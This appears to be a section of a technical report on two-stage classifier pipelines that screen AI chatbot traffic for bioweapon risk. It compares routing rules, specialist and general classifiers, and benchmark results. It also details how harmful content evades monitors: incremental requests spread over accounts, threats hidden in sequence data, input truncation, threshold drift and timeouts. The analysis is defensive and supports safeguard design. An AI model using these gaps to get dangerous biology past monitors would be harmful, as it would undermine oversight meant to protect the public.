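The software around a classifier can fail too. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A much larger failure involved contractors hired by outside vendors to give feedback on Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off blocking and logging for this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026.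 About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, and the classifiers did not run on any of them.

### The three routing rules on the same messages

The table shows how label, topic and suspicion routing would each handle four messages. These results are inferred from the rules, not tested. For suspicion routing, the first stage is a probe like Anthropic's, trained to detect CBRN harm and set to a low threshold.

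| Message | Label routing | Topic routing | Suspicion routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does polymerase do in DNA replication?" | Not escalated | Escalated | Probably not escalated |
| "The villain in my novel threatens a city with anthrax. How would the police respond?" | May be escalated as violence or weapons | Probably escalated | Probably escalated |
| "Our vaccine virus has stopped growing well. What could be wrong?" | Probably not escalated | Escalated | Depends on the threshold |
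| "What is this?", followed by an unlabelled protein sequence | Not escalated | Escalated if the filter recognises the sequence | Escalated if the activations reveal a dangerous protein |
| What the rule mainly escalates | Text with a recognised sign of harm | All recognisable biology | Text that resembles CBRN harm, including some harmless science |
| What it tends to miss | Dangerous requests in ordinary technical language | Biology that the filter doesn't recognise | Dangerous requests that score as harmless |

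Label routing may escalate the novelist's question because it contains an alarming word, even though it asks for nothing harmful. It may also pass over the vaccine question, which needs expert judgement because it could come from a vaccine company or from someone growing a dangerous virus.

Topic routing escalates the vaccine question because it is about a virus. Suspicion routing is more likely than label routing to escalate it, because the probe was trained on examples of CBRN harm and escalates on even slight suspicion. But how likely depends on whether those examples included laboratory questions worded this plainly.

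A probe might do better on the protein sequence than classifiers that read only text. If the chatbot recognises a toxin from its sequence, its activations may contain some sign of that. Cunningham and colleagues report no test on bare sequences, so this is only a possibility.

Topic routing looks like the safer choice for biology alone if a company can run the specialist on all biology traffic, because the first stage only has to recognise the subject. Suspicion routing suits a company that wants one cascade for several kinds of weapon, and it may work better when an attacker disguises the subject. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of the two on the same traffic.

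### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Claude Opus 5, in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5 instead of refusing it. Opus 5 is less capable in biology, so it could give an attacker less help. A student whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though not from the stronger model.

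Because a false alarm inconveniences the user less, Anthropic could set a much wider boundary. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so in practice the classifier worked much like a topic filter. The company chose this over delaying the model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier on it. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework should now mostly stay with Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The polymerase question would probably have triggered a fallback at launch but should no longer do so; the vaccine question probably still would.

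Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figure. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction came entirely from harmless requests or whether the classifier also misses more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also doesn't say in the announcement whether a probe still screens traffic first.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model with looser restrictions for vetted users, who can get access for biology through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. A vaccine researcher outside that programme can still ask Opus 5, but this fallback is least useful to such researchers, because the difference between the two models matters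 most in their work.

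## Whether the specialist is better than a general model

A second stage is worth running only if the specialist judges biology better than the general classifier does. The comparison has to hold false alarms equal, because any classifier can catch more by lowering its threshold. Let r_S(f) be the specialist's recall when it flags a share f of harmless biology, and r_G(f) the general classifier's recall at the same rate. The condition is:

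r_S(f) > r_G(f)

for whatever f the company will accept. Suppose a specialist catches 92% of harmful answers and a general classifier catches 90%. If the specialist also flags twice as many harmless answers, its extra two points may come from a lower threshold and not from any knowledge of biology. Matching is unnecessary only when one model has both the higher recall and the lower false positive rate.

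A specialist that fails this test can still improve the pipeline if its mistakes differ from the general classifier's. But a second general classifier with no training in biology might do the same.

### Constitutional BioGuard, from v3 to v4

Constitutional BioGuard is a good case study because jang1563 publishes its failures in detail. It is one author's research prototype, and all the results are self-reported.

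| Test | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest: harmless questions flagged | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K: harmless questions flagged | Not reported | 2.1% |
| WildGuard: harmful biology caught | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| WildGuard biology: F1 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| BioThreat-Eval: F1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

XSTest consists of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench-Hard-1K contains harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse. The WildGuard test uses biology items and their original labels from the dataset behind the WildGuard classifier.

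On the first and third tests, v3 was close to useless, since it flagged nearly everything harmless and missed nearly everything harmful. The steady F1 on BioThreat-Eval may hide a similar problem. A classifier that flags every item gets an F1 of 0.43 when about 27% of items are harmful, so v3 could have reached that score without distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones.

Version 4 is much better, but its recall of 32% would limit any pipeline built around it. Even with a perfect router (r1 = 1), the pipeline's recall would equal the specialist's, so it would miss 680 of every 1,000 harmful items in this test. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the specialist received 29 of the 30 harmful ones and would catch about nine of them at this recall. It also flags many harmless items. A recall of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.43 imply a precision of about 64%, so roughly a third of the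 items it flagged in the WildGuard test were labeled harmless.

The 32% applies at a threshold of 0.5. Since v4 flags so few harmless questions in XSTest and OR-Bench, a lower threshold might catch more harmful items without flagging too many harmless ones. The model card gives no recall at other thresholds and no general classifier's score on the same items, so it isn't enough to determine whether v4 meets the condition.

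### What v3 had learned instead

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right label in its training data but isn't what the label means. BioGuard v3 had learned to detect whether an answer complied with the request or refused it. If most unsafe training examples are answers that comply, and many safe ones are refusals, a classifier can do well by recognising phrases like "I can't help with that". It then fails on ordinary conversations, where nearly every answer complies. Such a classifier would flag the polymerase exchange, a compliant answer to a harmless question.

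jang1563 tested for this with a set of compliant answers based on BioThreat-Eval, some harmful and some harmless. Version 3 flagged all of them. For v4, jang1563 added training examples that break the link between the style of an answer and its label, and the new version flagged 44% of the harmful answers and 14% of the harmless ones.

The shortcut explains the 94% on XSTest, but it explains the 2% on WildGuard less easily, because a model that flags compliance should catch harmful answers that comply. Many of the harmful items in WildGuard may pair a dangerous question with a refusal, which v3 would have treated as safe.

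For a second-stage classifier, the 14% rate on the probe answers is more informative than the 0.0% and 2.1% rates on XSTest and OR-Bench. Those benchmarks cover many subjects, while a specialist behind a topic router receives almost only biology. The probe answers are probably harder than a typical student's question, so the rate on ordinary biology should be lower than 14%, but it could be well above 2%.

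### The leakage audit

An earlier version of the BioGuard results had a more striking headline result, a drop in the false positive rate on OR-Bench-Health, a set of harmless health questions, from 98.5% in v3 to 1.22% in v4. jang1563 then found that all of the test questions, with their correct labels, were among the training examples added for v4. The 1.22% therefore reflected memorization at least as much as the ability to classify new questions. The 2.1% on OR-Bench-Hard-1K replaced it as the headline result.

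The replacement is only slightly worse, so the improvement seems to extend to new questions. But there is no v3 figure on the new test, and the two sets come from the same benchmark family, so transfer between them may be easier than transfer to real traffic. The audit also led jang1563 to reclassify recall on biology items from two attack benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, as training performance. Earlier reports had described those items as held out from training.

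For a later classifier, jang1563 automated the check by computing a hash, a short code derived from the text, for every question. Identical questions have identical hashes, so a program can find duplicates quickly. The check found no overlap with the test sets, but it can't detect a lightly reworded training question, because changing even one comma produces a different hash.

### The versions that stayed unreleased

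jang1563 trained two variants of v5 and released neither. The second, PairCFR, takes its name from a training method that contrasts similar examples with opposite labels.

| Test | Target | v4 | v5 baseline | v5 PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K, harmless flagged | Under 5% | 2.1% | 55.3% | 0.0% |
| XSTest, harmless flagged | 0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard, harmful biology caught | At least 28% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 17.1% |
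| Harmless answers mixing refusal and compliance, flagged | Under 35% | 68% | 100% | 10% |

The baseline catches almost twice as much harmful biology as v4 but flags more than half of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. PairCFR has almost no false alarms but misses five in six harmful items. Although the three versions were trained differently, their results look much like those of one classifier at three thresholds. A version that was better at telling harmful biology from harmless prompts would raise recall without raising false alarms, and neither variant does.

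PairCFR and v4 each meet three of the four targets, but v4 misses the other by a wide margin. jang1563 kept v4 because PairCFR's recall was too low for a specialist, while the answers v4 gets wrong are artificial. That seems a sensible choice for a second stage.

### Six models on the same biology answers

The separate answer classifier, constitutional-bioguard-response, allows a direct comparison with general models. jang1563 first measured whether it was a specialist at all. Selectivity is the share of harmful biological answers that a classifier flags, divided by the share of other harmful answers that it flags:

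S = 0.853 / 0.825 = 1.03

A classifier that flagged 85% of harmful biology and 5% of other harm would have a selectivity of 17. This model's selectivity is 1.03, so in practice it is a general classifier. jang1563 attributes this to the training data, much of which came from a general safety dataset filtered for biology. Low selectivity is not a problem behind a biology router, where catching other kinds of harm is a bonus, but it suggests that the model learned what harmful answers have in common and little that is specific to biology.

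jang1563 then ran six models on 554 answers about biology, of which 343 were harmful and 211 harmless. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful answers caught | Recall | Harmless answers flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 320 | 0.933 | 30 | 0.142 |
| BioGuard response classifier | 0.184 billion | 316 | 0.921 | 41 | 0.194 |
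| WildGuard | 7 billion | 310 | 0.904 | 21 | 0.100 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 billion | 302 | 0.880 | 26 | 0.123 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 292 | 0.851 | 11 | 0.052 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 211 | 0.615 | 7 | 0.033 |

The general model, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, performs better than the specialist, BioGuard, without any threshold adjustment, because it catches more and raises fewer false alarms. Qwen3Guard-0.6B is about three times as large as BioGuard, although the model card describes it as the smaller of the two.

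The BioGuard classifier catches slightly more harmful answers than WildGuard but flags about twice as many harmless ones, so the two should be compared at the same false-positive rate. When jang1563 raised BioGuard's threshold until it flagged 10% of harmless answers, its recall fell to 0.878, compared with WildGuard's 0.904. BioGuard then caught about nine fewer of the 343 harmful answers, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the condition requires the specialist to be better, and this comparison doesn't indicate that it is.

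The BioGuard classifier would also add little as a second opinion. A McNemar test, which compares two models only on the items where they disagree, gave p = 0.248 for the original difference between BioGuard and WildGuard. Because the gap in recall was so small, that p-value implies that they disagreed on roughly 20 to 30 of the harmful answers. Blocking every answer that either model flagged would therefore have caught about 325 harmful answers, with at least 41 false alarms. Qwen3Guard-0.6B alone caught 320, with 30 false alarms.

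jang1563 advises anyone who needs a small answer classifier to use Qwen3Guard-0.6B, and offers the BioGuard model mainly to researchers who study how to evaluate such classifiers. The advice is sound on this evidence, with one reservation. Some of the test answers come from public safety datasets that the competing models may have seen in training, which would inflate their recall. jang1563 could remove duplicates only from BioGuard's own training data.

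Several other self-audits changed the results:

- The companion prompt classifier appeared to catch 98.3% of harmful questions. Its AUPRC was only 0.121, against 0.605 for the larger model that had taught it, because it gave high scores to nearly everything.
- A software library had loaded the model in a number format that made its calculations fail, so some early evaluations contained nothing but zeros or errors.
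- jang1563 had computed a statistical guarantee for the wrong version of the model. The corrected one says, with 95% confidence, that the classifier flags no more than 20% of harmless answers like those used to calibrate it.
- Training on dense but harmless technical text cut false alarms on held-out text of that kind from 28.8% to 1.6%. On other harmless answers the rate went from 18.5% to 19.4%, so the correction did not carry over.

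The prompt classifier's 98.3% recall would have looked excellent on its own. A company considering a specialist should therefore ask for the false positive rate on harmless biology alongside every recall figure, measured on the same kind of text.

### General classifiers on concealed threats

LatchBio's test suggests that general classifiers leave more for a specialist to do than recalls around 90% would imply. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the 33 concealed threats, the most of the six classifiers, but it also flagged 55% of the 40 legitimate research tasks. Nvidia's Nemotron passed 88% of the legitimate tasks but caught only 9% of the threats.

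Results on the two tests differ largely because jang1563's harmful answers state the harmful content in words, while many of LatchBio's threats are hidden in sequence data.

Even the 76% overstates how well Llama Guard 4 performed. It applied its weapons category, S9, 34 times to legitimate research, including vaccine work, and 3 times to real threats. It caught the threats mostly under S14, its category for abuse of a code interpreter, probably because the tasks contained scripts and sequence files. A pipeline that escalated only S9 flags would have sent the specialist a lot of malaria and Ebola research and almost none of the threats.

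Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, found a similar weakness when they asked general language models to judge protein sequences that chatbots had written. They first used software that predicts a protein's structure and toxicity to pick out the sequences that resembled real toxins. The best of five language models recognised only 17.5% of these. Nobody made the proteins to test the software's predictions, but the result suggests that a model trained on ordinary text judges sequences poorly.

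A specialist could therefore do much better than general classifiers on technical material. LatchBio did not test a small biology classifier, so it is unknown whether BioGuard or a similar model would do better on its test.

### Other biology classifiers

Few of the biology classifiers published in 2025 and 2026 come with a comparison to a general model. Quan and colleagues compared BioSafe-Guard, the classifier that flags requests to design toxins, with Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Tang's *BioGuard* (2026), a hackathon project unrelated to jang1563's, compared GPT-5.4, used as a filter, with a system that scores whole conversations. Meng and Zhang's *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) tested a runtime guardrail, which checks prompts and answers while the chatbot is in use, but did not compare it with a general classifier.

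| Specialist | Recall | False positive rate | General model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard (Quan and colleagues) | 98.9% | 1.0% | Llama Guard 3: about 84% at 11.3%; ShieldGemma: about 25% at 9.3% |
| BioGuard (Tang) | 28.9% | 0% | GPT-5.4: 100% at 4.5% |
| Biosecurity Agent, middle setting (Meng and Zhang) | 60.0% | 6.7% | None |

The specialist is clearly better than the general model on BioSafe-Guard's own test. BioSafe-Guard missed 7 of 631 requests for toxins and blocked 3 of 300 harmless protein requests, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 34 of the harmless ones. BioSafe-Guard has only 340 million parameters, so a specialist doesn't have to be large to beat a general model on a narrow task.

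The task is very narrow, though. Quan and colleagues kept the training and test prompts separate, but both sets came from the same protein database and had much the same form. When the researchers reworded requests to look like legitimate research, recall fell to 92.0%, which is still good.

A control experiment in the same paper shows that testing a classifier only on protein requests can be misleading. BioSafe-Guard starts from a language model trained on biomedical papers. For the control, Quan and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same 600 prompts, starting from a general language model. It did just as well on protein requests, with a recall of 97.5% and a false positive rate of 0.7%. But when they placed it in front of Gemini 3 Flash and asked ordinary biology exam questions, the share of correct answers fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, apparently because the control blocked about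 four in ten of the questions that Gemini would have got right. With BioSafe-Guard in front, the share was 93.2%. Biomedical pretraining therefore greatly reduced the blocking of other biology questions, though it barely affected how well the classifier caught toxin requests.

The general model did better in Tang's comparison. GPT-5.4 caught every harmful conversation while staying within Tang's 5% limit on false positives. Tang's system produced no false positives but missed seven in ten harmful conversations. The test conversations were synthetic, and GPT-5.4's perfect detection rate suggests they were easy for a frontier model to recognise. Cost is still a reason to reserve a frontier model for the second stage.

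Meng and Zhang's guardrail is a specialist built from rules. It can combine five checks: a list of virus-related keywords, near matches to those keywords, similarity in meaning to known harmful text, the presence of a long DNA or protein sequence, and a search for that sequence in a database of pathogens. By default, the prompt check leaves out the comparison of meaning and the database search. Meng and Zhang tried three keyword lists on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts:

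| Keyword list | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Chosen by people | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Comprehensive | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The longest list catches four more harmful prompts than the middle one, but it also blocks eleven more harmless ones. All of these rates are uncertain because there were only 30 prompts of each kind. The longest list also blocked more in a larger test of the keyword lists by themselves. When Meng and Zhang used them to filter a collection of coronavirus research papers, the longest list removed 70% of the records and the middle one removed 21%. Keywords are much better at identifying a prompt's subject than at identifying whether it is harmful, so they are better suited to routing prompts than to making the final decision.

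In *BioShield*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe a firewall that adds up the apparent harm in the current prompt, the harm in recent ones and the user's likely intent. In preliminary tests, 22.7% of attacks spread over several messages still succeeded. The paper gives no false positive rate and no result for a general classifier, so we can't yet tell from its figures whether the specialist is better than a general model.

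### What a laboratory's specialist might do better

The small open prototypes are weak evidence about the monitors that AI companies run. BioGuard v4 has 184 million parameters and accepts at most 512 tokens. A company can use a much larger model that accepts more text, along with labels from its own biologists. Anthropic's first stage also uses the chatbot's internal activations, which an outside developer can't access in a closed model.

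Expert labels have helped in a related task. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter for removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data. A keyword filter escalated every document with two or more listed terms, and a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents, partly labelled by experts, then decided which to remove. In the final part of the training data, the keywords alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, but the classifier cleared almost half of those, reducing the share to 5.0%. This is a working cascade with a biology specialist as its second stage, although it filters documents rather than conversations, and *Deep Ignorance* does not compare the classifier with a general safety model.

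Deployed systems provide some evidence too. While SecureBio was finishing its BioTIER benchmark, Google added a filter in front of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals of the prompts that models should always refuse rose by almost 30%, and the model still answered the harmless ones as before. This fits the condition of higher recall with no more false alarms, although SecureBio could not see what kind of classifier Google had added.

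Wintermute and colleagues found less encouraging results. When they gave GPT-5.5 routine research tasks, OpenAI's filters blocked 40% of them, while the model refused 4%. The model refused just 13% of the disguised threats. OpenAI intends to withhold some dual-use help from the public, so not all of those blocks are mistakes under its own policy. But the gap still fits their finding that refusals depend mainly on surface wording.

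Reasoning might help a specialist recognize threats disguised by their wording. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the disguised threats, up from 13%. The gain is small and based on few cases, because the providers' filters blocked so many tasks before the models could reason about them.

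In LatchBio's test, gpt-oss-safeguard usually discussed dual-use risk, but in 84% of its attempts at the concealed threats it concluded that the request was legitimate. Its reasoning was longer when it identified a threat, with a median of 343 words against 141 when it missed one. On legitimate tasks, its reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong, at 321 words against 202. Just giving a specialist more time to reason could therefore catch more threats but also block more research.

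OpenAI's reasoning monitor, which uses an expert-written taxonomy, caught 83.8% of the harmful biology examples in a 2025 OpenAI test. OpenAI published no result for a general classifier, such as its free moderation endpoint, on the same examples, so outsiders can't calculate how much of that recall comes from specialising in biology.

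## How content is lost between the stages

Even an accurate specialist can't stop harmful biology content that it never receives, sees only in part or judges too late. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the pipeline missed six of the 30 harmful ones. The first stage failed to escalate one, and the specialist cleared five. That example assumed both classifiers run on all the traffic meant for them, read the whole text and use thresholds that still suit each other. Each assumption can fail by accident, and people seeking harmful answers can exploit the same gaps.

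### Content that never reaches the specialist

The first stage's recall limits the recall of the whole pipeline, and the first stage can fail to escalate an exchange even when it detects a problem. LatchBio found that general classifiers sometimes flagged biological threats under unrelated categories, such as copyright, political planning or sexual content. If a pipeline sends only the weapons category to the specialist, a biological threat flagged as copyright won't reach it, and the dangerous answer may go out with a reminder about copyright.

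The first stage may also return no usable verdict. When LatchBio gave WildGuard long genetic sequences, the classifier sometimes repeated one meaningless line or wrote out invented sequences. A program that searches this output for a "yes" finds none, so the exchange passes unless the designers have set the program to escalate anything it can't parse. That rule should add few escalations, because garbled output is probably rare in ordinary conversation.

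Designers can reduce other misses by lowering the escalation threshold, though this sends more content to the specialist. They can also use evidence from outside the text, such as details about the account. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes a request for help with a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposed research focused on evading immunity, but the request triggered no alert at first. Anthropic noticed it because the account came from a reselling service. Account signals can also flag honest researchers, since they use private email and VPNs too.

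Another remedy that doesn't depend on escalation is to check stored conversations later. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists this kind of offline monitoring alongside real-time classifiers, access controls and a bug bounty. Offline monitoring finds harm only after the user has the answer, and only if the company keeps the conversation.

Some content goes unjudged because each stage's policy excludes it on the assumption that the other stage covers it. For example, a general policy may leave out toxins because a biology specialist exists, while the specialist's policy covers only organisms that replicate. This is most likely to happen in the border categories discussed earlier.

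OpenAI lists "policy gray areas" among the remaining risks of ChatGPT agent. Experts don't fully agree on which dual-use biology is dangerous, so the written boundary may let some high-risk content through. OpenAI considers this risk acceptable because its policy is cautious and more likely to refuse harmless requests. That argument is reasonable for content the monitor judges, but a cautious policy has no effect on content that never reaches the monitor.

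OpenAI's prelaunch tests also produced disagreements about the boundary. Sixteen testers with biosafety-related doctorates made 179 submissions, 16 of which scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. For each one, the company either made a fix or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The second outcome is possible only if the scoring rubric and the policy define dangerous content differently.

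The remedy is a single list, shared by both policies, that assigns an owner to every category and a default owner to everything else. Someone has to revise it whenever either policy changes.

### Content that arrives incomplete

BioGuard v4 accepts 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words of English, for the question and answer together. jang1563's usage code truncates longer inputs, and by default the software library cuts from the end of the longer text. If a 20-token question gets a 1,500-token answer, BioGuard receives the question and about the first third of the answer. If a user pastes in a long article and types a request underneath, the library may cut the request and keep the start of the article. In both cases BioGuard returns an ordinary score, with no sign that text is missing.

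The pipeline can instead split a long answer into pieces and send each one with the question. The 1,500-token answer needs four pieces, so the specialist does about four times the work. False alarms also increase. At BioGuard's 2.1% false-alarm rate on the OR-Bench test, a harmless answer split into four pieces would have up to an 8% chance of being flagged at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, because the pieces resemble each other. A dangerous procedure may also look harmless when split, so the pieces should overlap.

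The specialist may also lack context or data. An answer can be impossible to judge without its question, which is why Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers. The classifiers in LatchBio's test also can't open files, so LatchBio had to paste each task's data file into the prompt. If a live pipeline doesn't do the same, the specialist receives a request to "analyse the attached sequence" without the sequence. A whole viral genome would far exceed BioGuard's input limit, so a sequence-screening program is better suited to checking it.

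Language is a third gap. jang1563 describes BioGuard as English-centric, with no broad test of other languages, and advises users to normalise text (convert it to a standard form) before BioGuard processes it. A pipeline could translate other languages into English first, though this would add delay and mistranslate some technical terms. It should at least record that the specialist hasn't properly judged an exchange in, say, Turkish, because a low score from a classifier that can't process the language isn't evidence that the exchange is safe.

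### When one stage changes and the other doesn't

Upgrading the first stage can make the pipeline worse, even if the new version is a better classifier on its own. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless exchanges. The specialist flags 84% of the harmful exchanges it receives.

| First stage | Escalation threshold | Harmful escalated | Harmless escalated | Harmful caught |
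|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.30 | 900 | 5,000 | 756 |
| New version, old threshold | 0.30 | 700 | 1,000 | 588 |
| New version, new threshold | 0.10 | 940 | 5,000 | 790 |

The new version is better at separating harmful from harmless exchanges. At a threshold of 0.10, it escalates 40 more harmful exchanges than the old version and no more harmless ones. But it gives lower scores overall, so if the threshold stays the same, the pipeline catches 168 fewer harmful exchanges than before the upgrade. A team that monitors only costs and complaints would see an improvement, because the specialist has 71% less to process.

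In a system that averages the two stages' scores, such a shift can also change the final decision. Suppose the system blocks answers that score above 0, and a probe gives an exchange a logit of 1.0 while the external classifier gives it −0.8. With Anthropic's weights, the result is 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × (−0.8) = 0.19, so the system blocks the answer. If a retrained probe gives the same exchange 0.5, the result is −0.085 and the system releases the answer, although the external classifier and the threshold have not changed.

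Replacing the specialist can have a larger effect, as the far higher false alarm rate of BioGuard's unreleased v5 baseline showed.

The remedy is to choose a target rate and recalculate the threshold for every version. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold so that this stage, run alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They set the first stage's threshold so that it escalated the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal attack tests. A company can repeat both steps after each update, but it has to maintain the test sets and delay the release until it has the results.

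Two classifiers set to the same rate on a test set can still refuse different shares of traffic in use. Cunningham and colleagues set both the 2025 design and the exchange classifier to 0.1% on WildChat, yet in production the 2025 design refused almost twice as large a share of traffic as the exchange classifier. Differences in the traffic may explain part of the gap. A company therefore also needs to check the live rates after an update.

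Retraining can also change how much each stage catches. In *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025), Meng and Zhang report that continuous automated attacks and updates improved their guardrail's precision and recall, and that the check before the model answers then provided more of the protection. After such a change, a later stage tuned to the old mix of traffic would receive a different mix.

Outside testing tied to launches can miss updates made between them. The UK AI Security Institute has been testing OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025 under an ongoing arrangement that isn't tied to any one launch.

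### Errors that both stages share

Two classifiers can make the same mistake because they learned from similar text. In LatchBio's test, five of six classifiers refused the same four legitimate tasks. These were a Salmonella genome toolkit, a malaria gene drive, a cloning job for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. If the classifiers made their mistakes independently, fewer than one of the 40 legitimate tasks should have drawn five or more refusals. (This estimate uses each classifier's overall refusal rate and assumes about one half for Shieldstral, whose rate depends on its threshold.)

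LatchBio suspects that the classifiers were triggered by names associated with danger. If so, a second classifier of the same kind would do little to protect a malaria researcher from the first one's mistake.

A cascade loses the least content when its stages miss the same exchanges, but false alarms do more damage when both stages share them. The second stage is there partly to clear exchanges the first wrongly escalates, and it can't do that if the same disease name misleads both. Shared misses still matter to the wider system, because a chat model or offline monitor with similar training may miss those exchanges too.

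Pairing a text classifier with an activation probe or a sequence database reduces the overlap between the two stages' failures, although a sequence database doesn't help with ordinary prose. Biologists' labels on the cases where both stages failed are also useful but expensive.

### Harm spread over many exchanges

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can clear every step of a dangerous project. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that users rarely ask outright for a bioweapon and that the danger more typically comes from incremental, specialised help, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

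OpenAI lists incremental leakage as another remaining risk of ChatGPT agent. Users might ask for steadily more detail, or combine harmless pieces of information from several sessions. OpenAI considers the risk low because people without a biology background gained little from the agent in a test. They took two one-hour quizzes on creating biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without any language model, and could use search engines in both.

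| Quiz subject | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI designed the test to detect a large effect on novices within an hour, and the test is good evidence against such an effect. It is weak evidence about incremental leakage because OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months. The model's second pathway also concerns experts, who would know better which pieces to ask for and how to combine them.

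A pipeline can add up scores across an account. Suppose the specialist blocks at 0.5 and gives each exchange in a suspicious project a score of 0.2, so it blocks none of them. If the company reviews any account whose scores add up to more than 1.5 in a month, the eighth exchange triggers a review. But a biology student who asks 60 harmless questions in a month, each scoring 0.03, reaches 1.8 and triggers one too. Counting only scores above 0.1 would spare the student, but would miss a project split into steps small enough to score below that.

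Adding up scores also requires a record. If the first stage doesn't escalate an exchange, there is no specialist score to add. Some business services don't store conversations, and users can spread their questions over several accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of Anthropic's cases, people kept trying to regain access to Claude through services that retain no data after the company had banned their accounts.

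Even a reviewer who sees the whole project may not be able to tell what it is for. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity and identified about 35 distinct, potentially concerning research efforts, but couldn't be certain whether the people behind them intended harm. Account-level review therefore needs biologists and investigators as well as a running total.

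### Verdicts that come too late

When a chatbot shows its answer before the specialist has finished checking it, how much of it the user sees before a block depends on the chatbot's speed and the specialist's delay. At 60 tokens a second and a two-second delay, the user sees up to 120 tokens, or about 90 words. That is harmless in most answers but could be enough to convey one important detail.

OpenAI warns that users of ChatGPT agent might briefly see forbidden biological information in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the agent's visible steps, even when the monitor blocks the final answer. It expects such text to rarely be detailed enough to enable harm. This is plausible for short summaries, but OpenAI doesn't report measuring how much detail appears. The agent's visible steps may contain more detail, depending on which files and pages they show.

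The system therefore has to hold back the visible steps as well as the answer until the specialist has finished. Under topic routing, this makes everyone who asks about biology wait, unless the system holds output back only in higher-risk cases, as OpenAI does.

Delay is more harmful with agents because they act as well as write. A company can't always undo an order or recall an email the way it can remove text from a screen. The specialist should finish checking such an action before the agent carries it out.

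### Timeouts and default decisions

When a classifier crashes or takes too long, the pipeline has to act without a verdict. It either lets the exchange continue (default-allow) or stops it (default-block).

OpenAI reports a "system reliability" above 99.9% for each tier of ChatGPT agent's monitoring, which presumably means that more than 99.9% of checks run successfully. Suppose 0.1% of checks fail at random in the earlier example, where the first stage reads a million exchanges and the specialist reads 19,200.

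| Stage that fails | Exchanges without a verdict | Expected harmful exchanges among them | Harmless exchanges stopped under default-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000 | 0.03 | About 1,000 |
| Specialist | 19 | 0.03 | About 19 |

If a classifier fails, allowing the exchange by default lets through the same small amount of harm at either stage, but blocking it by default is about 50 times as disruptive at the first stage as at the second. Blocking at the first stage would stop 1,000 harmless exchanges, about five times the 192 that the specialist wrongly flags in that example. When the first stage fails, it is better to escalate the exchange, which gives the specialist about 5% more to read. If the specialist fails, the system can retry and then block, or fall back to a weaker model.

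These figures assume random failures, but real failures may cluster. Long inputs take longer to process, and WildGuard's breakdowns occurred on long genetic sequences, so default-allow may let through more harmful biology than the table shows. Escalating everything during a complete first-stage outage would overload the specialist, so the designers need a separate plan for that case, such as pausing the more capable model.

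Default-block can also inflate a test's results. *Can you create a python script to translate a DNA sequence*, a write-up of a hackathon project on biological risk, includes a run in which an AI agent's screening tool matched one of three sequences to Lassa virus. The agent then crashed, and the team recorded the crash as a refusal. Blocking was the safe result, but the crash doesn't show whether the agent would have refused.

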